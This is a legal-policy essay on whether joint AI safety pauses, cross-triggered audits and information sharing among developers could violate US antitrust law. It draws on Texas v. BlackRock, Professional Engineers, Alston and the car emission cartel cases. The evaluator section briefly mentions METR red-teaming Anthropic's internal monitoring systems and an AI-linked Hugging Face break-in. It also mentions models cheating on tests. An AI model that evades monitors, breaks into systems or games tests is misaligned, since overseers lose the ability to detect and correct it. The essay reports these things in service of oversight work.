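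The timing of the fall in coal output complicates the states' case. Much of it came in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for power, but the three firms did not all belong to the same climate initiative until 2021. Total output then rose between 2020 and 2022. Judge Jeremy Kernodle accepted 2019 as a plausible baseline, since output in 2022 might have been even higher without the alleged scheme, and left the economic questions for later. BlackRock attributes the decline to years of falling demand from coal-fired power plants, and S&P Global (2025) reported that broader economic and logistical forces appeared to have limited production.

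### The federal agencies take the states' side

The Justice Department and the FTC, which did not bring the case, gave their view of it in a joint statement of interest filed on May 22, 2025. According to the press release, reproduced in Mintz (2026), this was the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on the antitrust implications of common shareholdings.

Much of the statement concerned Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquiring or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition. The section exempts people who buy shares only as an investment and do not use them to reduce competition. The agencies argued that an asset manager keeps this protection when it discusses good governance with a company's directors, but may lose it by discouraging competition among the companies in which it holds shares. They also argued that Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies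 fully to coordinated restraints with environmental or social aims, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

BlackRock replied that the case rested on "an absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders", as quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *DOJ, FTC Side Against Largest Asset Managers in ESG-Related Coal Suit*. But Kernodle adopted much of the agencies' reading of Section 7.

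### What survived

| Claim | Ruling of August 1, 2025 |
|---|---|
| The firms used their shares to reduce competition (Clayton Act, Section 7) | Goes ahead |
| They agreed to press coal companies to cut output (Sherman Act, Section 1) | Goes ahead |
| They agreed to make coal companies disclose future output (Sherman Act, Section 1) | Goes ahead |
| They broke nine states' own antitrust laws | Goes ahead, because both sides accepted that these claims follow the federal ones |
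| BlackRock misled investors about some of its funds | Goes ahead under Texas, Montana and Iowa law and one Nebraska statute; dismissed under Louisiana law and another Nebraska statute |

The states argued that joining the initiatives was direct evidence of an agreement, but Kernodle disagreed. Direct evidence has to refer explicitly to an understanding between the conspirators, as a recorded call about fixing prices would. He wrote that signing a climate initiative announced a commitment to the public but was "not necessarily a commitment by Defendants to each other". The states had also conceded that some signatories were not part of the alleged conspiracy.

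The Section 1 claims therefore depended on circumstantial evidence, and Kernodle called the question "a close call". He began with the firms' parallel conduct. BlackRock and Vanguard joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day in 2021, and State Street followed a few weeks later. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to cut their emissions. All three firms repeated the initiatives' goals in public. BlackRock and State Street then voted against coal company directors or withheld their votes, citing poor climate disclosure. Vanguard met the managers of at least four of the companies.

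He added three plus factors:

- The firms shared a moral motive, because they believed they had to fight climate change.
- They shared an economic motive, because they had billions of dollars in the coal companies.
- They had allegedly agreed to press those companies for information about future production.

The moral motive is weak evidence of an agreement, because a firm that feels bound to fight climate change has a reason to act whether or not its rivals do. Kernodle partly answered this by noting that each firm's pressure was more likely to work if the others joined in. No single firm could outvote the other shareholders, but together the three held a quarter to a third of most of the companies. Even so, a firm's reason to want its rivals' help does not prove that it arranged for that help. The Ninth Circuit gave a common motive little weight in the guitar makers' case, and its decisions,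 unlike Kernodle's, bind the court hearing *Buist*.

### The firms' defense

The firms replied that each had acted for itself. They said they had mostly joined and left the initiatives at different times and had not voted identically on each director. Vanguard had never joined Climate Action 100+, and the states did not allege that it had voted against any coal company's directors. The firms also cited their own statements that they would keep acting independently, in line with their duties and their clients' wishes.

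Kernodle held that conspirators need not play equal parts or act at exactly the same moment. The question was whether they had taken similar actions toward the same goal. He treated the statements of independence as one side of a factual dispute. If the firms did vote on their own judgment, as they promised, they can present evidence of that later in the case, but the statements did not spare them from having to litigate to that point.

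The firms also compared the initiatives to trade associations, which are not conspiracies just because competitors belong to them. In the precedent they cited, an association licensed its logo for products that met its standards, but manufacturers could sell products without the logo. Kernodle thought the climate initiatives were different because they asked members for commitments and had goals that threatened the whole coal industry. He added that he was not suggesting the initiatives themselves were the venue of an illegal agreement.

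The judge mentioned the firms' departures only in rejecting the argument about different dates. He did not decide whether a firm that leaves an initiative also leaves any conspiracy connected with it. Vanguard had left the asset managers' initiative in 2022, well before the states sued, and it remained a defendant. Withdrawing from a conspiracy generally limits a company's liability for what happens afterward, but not for harm already done.

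### A settlement and an unfinished case

Vanguard settled on February 25, 2026, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, a small sum for a company that manages trillions, and to give the states some evidence for the rest of the case. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the other terms include five-year commitments. Vanguard will vote its US funds' shares solely to earn investors the best long-term returns. It will not urge any company to take a particular course to reduce carbon emissions, or threaten to sell shares to influence a company. It must also leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, and stay out of any organization that requires its members to make climate commitments.

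The Missouri Attorney General's Office called these the strongest such commitments in the industry, while Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that they largely restate what asset managers already do. The promise to vote for investors' returns does sound routine, but Vanguard also gave up the right to ask a company to cut its emissions, even when acting alone. Section 1 would not have barred such a unilateral request, so the settlement restricts Vanguard more than a win for the states on their Section 1 claims necessarily would have.

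BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March 2026 they asked Kernodle to dismiss the claims based on what people paid for electricity, arguing that those payments were too remote from anything they did as shareholders. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, a chronology that runs to May 2026, lists further arguments from both sides but no ruling.

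The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated some of the same conduct under different rules, looking at Climate Action 100+'s support for a 2021 campaign to replace three ExxonMobil directors. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the commission decided in October 2026 not to bring charges. But the commission warned that joining an organization that aims to influence control of a particular company could count against an investor that wants to file the short disclosure form for passive shareholders. A firm's membership can therefore become evidence in a securities case as well as an antitrust one.

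### How AI pledges compare

| | Asset managers' climate pledges | Seoul commitments | Reciprocal pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the output? | Coal companies, under pressure from shareholders | Each developer | Each developer |
| Does the pledge name a reduction? | Net zero emissions, which the states equate with less coal | Only if a company's own threshold is crossed and its safeguards fall short | Yes, a halt or slowdown |
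| Do members monitor one another? | They can see public votes and statements | They can read one another's published policies | They need proof that rivals have stopped |
| Is each member independent? | The firms said so, and the judge left the question open | Each sets and applies its own thresholds | Each acts only if the others do |

The asset managers did not mine coal themselves, so the states have to prove that they used their shares to change what the coal companies did. A plaintiff suing AI developers could skip that step, because developers decide for themselves what to train and release.

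The same difference led Kernodle to apply the rule of reason to the asset managers instead of the per se rule. He wrote that competitors who agree to reduce output in their own industry break the law per se, but that the states had alleged something new, an agreement among investors to press companies in another industry. AI developers who agreed to pause would be reducing output in their own industry, so they could not rely on that distinction. They would have to argue that a pause for safety is itself too unfamiliar for the per se rule.

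The states could treat a net-zero pledge as a promise to cut coal production because they alleged that a coal company has no other realistic way to cut its emissions. That inference is weaker for the Seoul commitments, because a developer whose model crosses a threshold can improve its safeguards and then release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. A plaintiff challenging a reciprocal pause would not need the inference, because the developers promise the reduction itself.

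Some of the most damaging statements about coal came from documents the asset managers had not written. The net-zero initiative's partner organizations expected signatories to stop supporting coal companies that were expanding. A Climate Action 100+ paper equated net zero with coal production that "declines towards zero". The firms objected that they had never joined that statement, but Kernodle deferred this question too. AI developers would face a similar problem if they joined a standards body and its staff published a paper calling for slower progress, even if the members' own commitments covered only testing.

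Monitoring creates a separate risk. Kernodle allowed the claim about disclosure to proceed because coal companies could have used the information to work out one another's production plans. The disclosures required by the Seoul commitments are much less revealing. Rivals can learn from a published threshold what would make a company stop, but not how much computing it plans to use next year. Developers in a reciprocal pause would need to know whether their rivals were training and when they might resume, which is closer to the information about future output that concerned the judge. Almazora adds that the SEC found pension funds in Climate Action 100+ pushing the asset managers to take a tougher line. If one developer similarly pressed another to keep a pledge, a plaintiff could argue that they had made the pledge to each other.

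Kernodle's distinction between a promise to the public and a promise to competitors helps the Seoul signatories most. Under his reasoning, their signatures alone would not be direct evidence of an agreement. They might be circumstantial evidence, because all sixteen companies joined on the same occasion and share a concern about catastrophic risk. But a plaintiff would also need to show that the companies then acted together, as the asset managers allegedly did when they voted their shares and lobbied coal companies. A company's decision to apply its own threshold to its own model would not be comparable to that conduct.

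That distinction might not protect a reciprocal pause. Matching promises refer to what the two developers would do together, so a plaintiff could argue that the documents themselves are direct evidence of an agreement. A clause stating that each developer acts independently would not help much, because the condition in the same document contradicts it.

### Other limits of the precedent

The Clayton Act claim mostly doesn't apply to AI pledges because it depends on shareholdings. Google, which has invested in Anthropic, is a partial exception, but the *Buist* subscribers sued only under Section 1. The *BlackRock* ruling also comes from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

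Another early ruling involves companies that control their own output, as AI developers do. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that a federal judge in New Mexico has let the core of a proposed class action proceed against Hess, Pioneer and other oil producers. The plaintiffs allege that the producers conspired to slow shale oil production to raise prices. The alleged conspiracy is closer in form to a joint AI pause, though AI developers would say their purpose was safety.

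Michigan had less success with a claim that companies had held back a technology, alleging that oil companies raised consumers' costs by colluding to delay the energy transition. According to *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026), the court dismissed the suit in September because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused energy overcharges. AI subscribers have fewer causal steps to prove because they buy directly from the companies they accuse. They might estimate their losses by comparing the defendants' progress with that of developers outside the alleged agreement, much as Texas compared listed coal companies with private ones.

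The consumer protection claims against BlackRock matter even to a developer that makes no agreement with anyone and so falls outside Section 1. BlackRock had told investors that four of its funds did not follow an environmental, social or governance strategy, but its net-zero pledge covered all the assets it managed. Judge Kernodle held that this could plausibly have misled investors who wanted to avoid such strategies. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises a safety threshold and quietly ignores it might face a state consumer protection claim.

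## How safety reasons are weighed once an agreement exists

Even if plaintiffs proved an agreement, AI developers could still try to justify their pause by the danger of their models. A court would consider that justification under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule. Since 1978, however, the U.S. Supreme Court has required justifications under the rule of reason to be about competition, and the danger of a product is not obviously about competition. The design of a pause therefore affects both which rule applies and whether the developers have a usable defense under it.

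### A bare promise and a limited one

If two rival developers each promise not to release a more capable model for a year, and their contract does nothing else, antitrust lawyers call the agreement a naked restraint. This is the kind of pause most likely to be judged under the per se rule.

Suppose Alder and Birch instead set up a joint laboratory that tests whether their unreleased models can help with biological weapons. If either company's model fails, both hold back models with the same ability until a fix passes the test, for at most 90 days, and carry on with everything else. Because the promise to hold back supports a joint project, it is an ancillary restraint, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. The idea is older than the Sherman Act. In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), an English court enforced a baker's promise not to compete with the man who had bought his bakery.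 The promise covered only the bakery's area and a limited time. Without such promises, few people would pay much for a business.

A pause is ancillary to a testing program only if the testing needs it, so putting both in the same contract is not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in 2025, as Felstead describes, and a plaintiff would point out that they did so without a pause. Alder and Birch could reply that unreleased models are different, since a company has little reason to submit one, or to report a failure honestly, if its rival can use the delay to overtake it. That is a decent argument for pausing while a fix is tested, but it does not justify a year without new models.

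| Feature | Closer to the per se rule | Closer to the rule of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | None, apart from withholding products | Shared tests or a safety standard that the pause supports |
| Trigger | A date the companies choose | A failed test with a pass mark set in advance |
| Who applies it | The competitors | An independent evaluator |
| What stops | All more capable models | Models with the dangerous ability |
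| When it ends | When the companies agree to resume | When a fix passes, or at a fixed limit |

Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason. But a price term could undermine an otherwise careful design. If Alder and Birch also agreed not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research, a court might condemn that term per se despite their good intentions.

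The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) gives some support to the argument that a safety pause is too unfamiliar for the per se rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote that courts should condemn a restraint this quickly only after "considerable experience" with its type. No court has ruled on an AI safety pause, but courts have often seen competitors agree to sell less, so the result depends on how broadly a judge defines the type. A judge would probably call Alder and Birch's one-year promise familiar, because it differs from an ordinary output cartel mainly in its motive. The argument for unfamiliarity is much stronger for the 90-day version.

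Courts also have an intermediate option, a "quick look", in which they reject an obviously harmful agreement after a short review of its justifications. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, such as the number of players on a team. It still struck the limits down after an abbreviated review. AI developers would find it difficult to avoid the per se rule on the same ground, because they already sell models without a joint pause.

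### The engineers' ban on bidding

The leading case on safety as a defense, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), concerned engineers who design bridges, airports and factories. The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. In July 1964 it adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding. Members could not give a client a price to compare with other engineers' prices until the client had chosen an engineer, and they had to withdraw if the client insisted on one. The society did not set fees; the client could negotiate a fee with the chosen engineer and, if the talks failed, start again with another.

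When the government sued in 1972, the society admitted nearly all of this but defended the rule on safety grounds. It argued that good design takes more of an engineer's time than bad design, and that bidding would push fees down, tempt engineers who had bid too low to do inferior work, and leave the public with dangerous structures. The trial court struck the rule down without deciding whether any of this was true. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have examined those claims.

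The Supreme Court held that the trial court did not need to test the factual basis of the society's safety defense before rejecting it. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not allow every reasonable argument. A court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and may not ask whether competition is good for the public in a particular industry, because Congress has already decided that it is. Stevens called the safety defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The defense also amounted to an admission that the ban restrained prices, since the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have left them.

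Stevens reasoned that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made. Congress had assumed that competition improves safety as well as price, since buyers care about both. Stevens held that judges could not make exceptions even if this assumption sometimes fails.

The usual argument for a joint AI pause is that racing makes developers careless. The engineers made the same kind of argument about competitive bidding in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, and the rule of reason, as Justice Stevens described it, does not allow it. A developer could therefore escape the per se rule and still lose because the court would not consider its strongest justification.

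Under the opinion, an engineer acting alone could still refuse to quote a price until he understood the job, and a client could still ignore price. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by roughly the society's method, but Stevens replied that one buyer's preference did not entitle the sellers to impose it on all other buyers. In a footnote, he accepted safety-related limits on how a product is marketed if they do not harm competition and are reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding liability. The society could also ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids.

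Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wanted to leave more room for arguments like the engineers'. He thought the Court did not need to decide whether the rule of reason could ever count benefits other than competition when applied to a profession's rules. A medical association's minimum standards, for example, might reduce the number of doctors and still be worth having. But he too would have struck down the engineers' ban. He called it "grossly overbroad" because it applied even when a client had given every engineer complete information about the project. Even the justice most open to the engineers' kind of argument expected a safety rule to fit the danger, so a halt to all frontier training because of one dangerous ability would probably have failed his test too.

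### The best reply for AI

AI developers could answer that Stevens's reasoning assumes the people at risk are buyers, who can make competition improve safety by choosing a safer product. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have bought an AI subscription. Developers gain customers by releasing early and do not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so competition may reward releasing a model too early. Felstead gives this reason for thinking a court might be lenient toward some pauses.

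This is a strong economic argument but a weaker reading of the 1978 case. A collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, and Stevens mentioned harm to "the public at large" when he refused to make an exception. The developers would have to persuade a court that the legal rule changes because AI disasters differ in scale or because some might be irreversible. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in arguments like that. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against criminal defense lawyers who had together refused court appointments until the government paid them more, and it would not consider whether their boycott served some larger social good. Unlike those lawyers, a pausing developer might not be seeking more money, but the Court's refusal did not depend on the lawyers' motive.

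*Alston* unanimously confirmed both decisions. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college sport, had limited what colleges could give their athletes, and it asked for leniency partly because it served higher education. Gorsuch answered that an industry with special characteristics should raise them with Congress. The Court did not adopt Blackmun's more flexible approach, even for an association of schools.

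The developers would do better to argue that safety is a quality buyers value. A hospital or bank choosing between Alder's model and Birch's cannot easily tell which is safer, and an accident at either company might frighten customers away from both. If a common test gave buyers confidence, more of them might buy, and the companies could compete on their models' scores. Stevens himself listed safety among the things that buyers bargain for. The developers would then be arguing that the agreement helps competition work, rather than that competition is too dangerous for AI.

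The argument supports the testing better than the pause. If customers want safe models, each developer already has a reason to supply them, so the companies would need to explain why buyers could not trust the test results unless rivals also held their models back. Calling a slower pace part of the product would not be enough, because Gorsuch wrote that a firm cannot make a restraint immune by relabeling it as a product feature.

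*Alston* also shows how a court would examine such a claim. The rule of reason usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also has a benefit for competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with a substantially less restrictive agreement.

Plaintiffs in rule of reason cases usually fail at the first step, where they must show substantial harm. A brief by 65 professors, which Gorsuch cited, counted 897 rule of reason decisions since 1977 and found that 809 ended at that step. A challenge to a pause by developers with a small share of the market might fail the same way, because customers could go elsewhere. But a pause meant to slow the frontier has to include most of the companies at the frontier, which removes that defense.

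At the second step, the NCAA argued that fans valued amateur sport as something different from professional sport. Its economist had interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its schools, whom the defense lawyers had chosen, but had not studied any standard measure of demand. The trial court was unpersuaded. Developers would similarly need evidence from customers, such as contracts lost because buyers did not trust a model. Warnings about catastrophe from their own executives would not be enough, because they are evidence of danger rather than customer demand.

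The trial court accepted that limits on pay unrelated to education might help preserve demand, and left them in place. It struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and tutoring, because colleges could offer those without their athletes being confused with professionals. The Supreme Court upheld this result. It added that defendants need not use the least restrictive rule possible, and that judges should not strike down an agreement over small differences.

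An objective trigger matters most at this third step. If a pause begins with a failed test, covers only models with the ability at issue, and ends when a fix passes, a plaintiff will struggle to propose a much narrower pause that works as well. A court would be unlikely to condemn a 90-day limit merely because 75 days might have been enough. A plaintiff could more easily attack a year-long halt to all training by pointing to the shorter, narrower version. But the developers must still show a benefit to competition at the second step. The trigger does not supply one, so even a perfectly calibrated pause could fail.

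### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust cases for jointly slowing technology that would have protected the public. In early 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over exhaust-control devices, which the federal government had encouraged the companies to work on together. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the suit accused them of using that cooperation to hinder and delay the technology, starting as early as 1953.

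The alleged conspiracy covered research, development, manufacture and installation, and the purchase of other people's patents, as the court recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). The companies settled that autumn through a consent decree, which a court makes binding. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

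No court found that the carmakers had delayed anything. Plaintiffs in later suits relied on a 1955 patent-sharing agreement and on acts of delay that the court in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* called "somewhat undefined." They conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The smog case is therefore weak evidence of what the companies did, although it is a good guide to what the Justice Department was prepared to challenge.

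The European Commission did reach a finding in its case. Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held frequent technical meetings about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, as JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021) reports. The cleaning system sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding on average consumption, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. By settling these details together, the companies avoided competing to make cars cleaner than the law required.

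The Commission treated the agreement as an infringement "by object", so it did not have to prove harmful effects. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* notes that the Commission had never before found that a limit on technical development was a cartel. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen Group a total of €875 million, after a 20% reduction that, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*, applied to all the carmakers. All five companies admitted taking part, but Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

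These cases help the *Buist* plaintiffs in one respect. American and European enforcers treated slower technical progress as a harm to competition, without alleging that anyone had fixed car prices. The subscribers likewise complain about the pace of improvement.

Developers would reply that the carmakers made the public less safe, whereas a pause is meant to make it safer. That difference could well influence a prosecutor deciding whether to sue. The argument is weaker in court, because the Justice Department's complaint was that the companies had stopped competing to develop a product, and developers who pause do the same. But both groups of carmakers settled, so neither case set a precedent for how to treat a delay that protects people.

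The European case also suggests how to write a shared safety standard. If Alder and Birch agree on a minimum level of protection against misuse, each can still win customers by doing more. But if they agree that neither will exceed that minimum, perhaps because extra safeguards are expensive and annoy users, they are doing what the carmakers did. Ashurst notes that European law can still permit competitors to cooperate on sustainability when doing so is pro-competitive.

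A pause could also hold back protective technology by accident. A model that finds unknown security flaws can help defenders fix them as well as help attackers exploit them, so stopping work on it may delay defenses too. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers would also stop publishing research related to a dangerous model, which might include research on how to make it safe. Developers could reduce the resemblance to the smog case by exempting work on safeguards from the pause and leaving each company free to publish that work.

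## Outside evaluators and the sharing of information

A reciprocal pause that begins with a failed test works only if somebody runs the test and tells the other developers the result. A company that applies its own threshold needs to know only what its own model can do. OpenAI, for example, could halt work on Astra in August 2026 without knowing anything about Google's training runs. Outside evaluators may still make such a company's claims easier to believe.

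In a reciprocal pause, each company's decision depends on what the others are doing in their data centers. The companies therefore need some information about one another's unannounced work, which is the information antitrust lawyers most want to keep from competitors. The legal risk depends largely on what an outside evaluator passes on and to whom.

### Reports to the developer and the public

METR, which has tested models for several rival developers, usually reports to the developer and then to the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The information moved in five steps:

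1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its work was progressing.
2. METR prepared a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its own nonpublic information METR could disclose.
4. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.
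5. METR published the report.

METR did not have to give one company another's private report at any step. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* says that such comparisons put more pressure on developers to behave well, but also give them more to lose by sharing information. Avoiding comparisons also lowers the antitrust risk, since each developer could learn from a ranking of unreleased models how far ahead or behind it was.

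METR let any company leave the pilot without public notice until the company had approved the release of its information. That was a reasonable way to persuade four rivals to join, but it would not work for a pause, because a company that had resumed training would have the best reason to leave quietly.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

Under Anthropic's September 2026 commitment, evaluators see much more. Amodei wanted them to report incidents, check whether a company kept its safety commitments, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for this access. The behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before the point at which outsiders usually test a model, so a test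 just before release could not have caught it.

Anthropic started giving METR this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a veto over an earlier, lighter review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but did not block or redact it.

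Anthropic can still redact nonpublic information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. These terms affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

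An antitrust lawyer would welcome those redactions because they kept one developer's research secrets from its rivals. But they also left readers to trust METR on much of the argument. There is some evidence that METR's review adds assurance. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The public learned this only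 because METR had read both versions.

Anthropic's commitment carries little Section 1 risk, because it doesn't depend on what competitors do and the evaluators don't report to those competitors. But the same evaluator may work for several rivals. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems for a report published in March 2026, and one of its employees helped do the same at OpenAI for a report published that October. Using the same evaluator doesn't create an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, just as hiring the same accountant wouldn't create one between two banks. The risk begins if the evaluator passes one company's plans to the other, or if one company's contract requires it to act on what the evaluator finds at the other.

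### How separate contracts can join up

The mutual-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme includes that kind of contract. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each hire the same auditor and never speak to one another. Alder's contract requires it to pause work on similar models if the auditor reports that a Birch or Cedar model has failed a test. Birch and Cedar sign matching contracts.

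Alder may never see the other two contracts, but its own contract makes little commercial sense without them. Alder would be promising to stop when a rival's model failed, even though its rivals had promised nothing in return. When Birch's model fails, the auditor notifies Alder and Cedar, and all three stop. Each has given up some freedom to compete because it expects the others to do the same.

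In a hub-and-spoke case, a plaintiff has to prove an understanding among the competitors, which lawyers call the rim. The FTC proved one against Toys "R" Us with evidence that the company had carried assurances between toy makers. A plaintiff suing Alder might need only the contracts, since each makes one developer's pause depend on a rival's test.

An independent auditor and objective tests might help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they would not help Alder show that there was no agreement. To help show that, the developers could remove the cross-trigger. The auditor would then report Birch's result only to Birch and publish a general warning about the dangerous ability without naming Birch. Alder would test its own model and apply its own threshold. This would be much safer legally, but Birch might have to stop alone, the outcome Alaga and Schuett wanted to prevent.

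| | Ordinary outside evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Common auditor with cross-triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Models and selected internal information | Internal tools, training processes and safety practices | All participants' frontier models |
| Who gets its findings | The developer, then the public | The developer, then the public after redactions | The developer and its rivals |
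| When rivals learn of them | Around publication | On publication | When a model fails |
| What rivals must do | Nothing | Nothing | Pause similar work |

### The law on exchanging information

Competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price or a limit on output. The leading case, *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), involved cardboard box makers that supplied about 90% of shipments from plants in the Southeast. When a competitor asked, each company usually disclosed the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. None had promised to follow another's price, and each could stop sharing at any time.

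The Supreme Court held that this reciprocal exchange was concerted action, and that it was unlawful because it tended to keep prices within a narrow range in a market with few major sellers and nearly identical products. The Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not illegal per se, since they can make markets work better. Courts therefore look at the structure of the market and the type of information exchanged.

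Frontier AI also has few major sellers, but its products differ more than cardboard boxes do and change much faster, which makes it harder for developers to coordinate by watching one another. But a training schedule reveals a company's plans, and courts generally worry more about companies sharing future plans than past sales.

For many years companies could rely on a federal safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the Justice Department and the FTC would not ordinarily bring a case. Health care guidance from 1996 protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them and the data were more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none could account for more than 25% of it, and the results could not allow anyone to identify an individual company's data. Other industries followed these conditions by analogy. The Justice Department withdrew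 the guidance in February 2023, and the FTC did so that July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and in early 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement.

Withdrawing a safe harbour doesn't make the conduct it covered illegal, but the Justice Department has since argued in private lawsuits that some of the old precautions may not be enough. In March 2025 it filed a statement in a case about MultiPlan, whose software recommends what health insurers should pay doctors outside their networks. The Department argued that competitors who jointly use a pricing algorithm may harm competition even if they remain free to reject its recommendations.

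Two filings from 2026 are more relevant to a shared auditor. In a February case about frozen potato producers who shared data through PotatoTrack, the Department argued that competitors may be acting together if they share information and expect the same in return, even through a third party. It also argued that sharing combined figures about the past can harm competition. In a March case about turkey producers and the data service Agri Stats, it argued that plaintiffs need not show that the producers exchanged data about individual companies. Arnold & Porter notes that the Department took no position on the merits of either case. The filings do not bind a judge, but an AI developer could no longer assume that hiring an intermediary and averaging the data would protect it from antitrust liability.

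### A test limited to released models

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of these problems when they tested each other's models in 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards so the testers could see a little more than ordinary customers could. The companies published their findings that August.

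The exercise revealed little about either company's plans. The companies had already trained and released the models, and neither needed to know how much computing power the other had reserved for its next one. Any customer could have tested much of what the models could do. Neither company promised to hold back a model if the other found a problem. A plaintiff would have had trouble describing this as more than two companies inspecting each other's products and publishing what they found.

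Tests of unreleased models would have been riskier because OpenAI would have learned that a new Claude model existed, what it could do and perhaps roughly when Anthropic would launch it. Felstead suggests that the companies may have kept to public models because they feared regulatory scrutiny. They also had a commercial reason not to show a rival their next product, so their choice is only weak evidence that antitrust law discouraged a deeper test.

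Verifying a pause would require handling information that the 2025 exercise left out. The verifier could usually give rivals an answer that reveals much less than the underlying data.

| Sensitive information | How a rival might use it | What rivals need to know for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training schedule | Slow down, knowing that no competing model is due soon | Whether a prohibited training run is under way |
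| Release dates | Delay an improvement or a price cut until it has to respond | Whether a model covered by the pause is on sale, which is public |
| Compute plans | Estimate the size of the next model and adjust its own spending | Whether prohibited training has used more than the agreed amount |
| Unreleased capabilities | Hold back its own model after learning that it is ahead | Whether a model has the ability that triggers the pause |

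Developers can also share a lot of safety knowledge, such as how to detect when a model is cheating on a test, without revealing their plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Sharing a fix for a flaw is usually easier to defend than sharing the date a company expects to apply it, because the fix can improve every company's product and the companies can still compete on when they launch.

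### Safeguards and their cost in assurance

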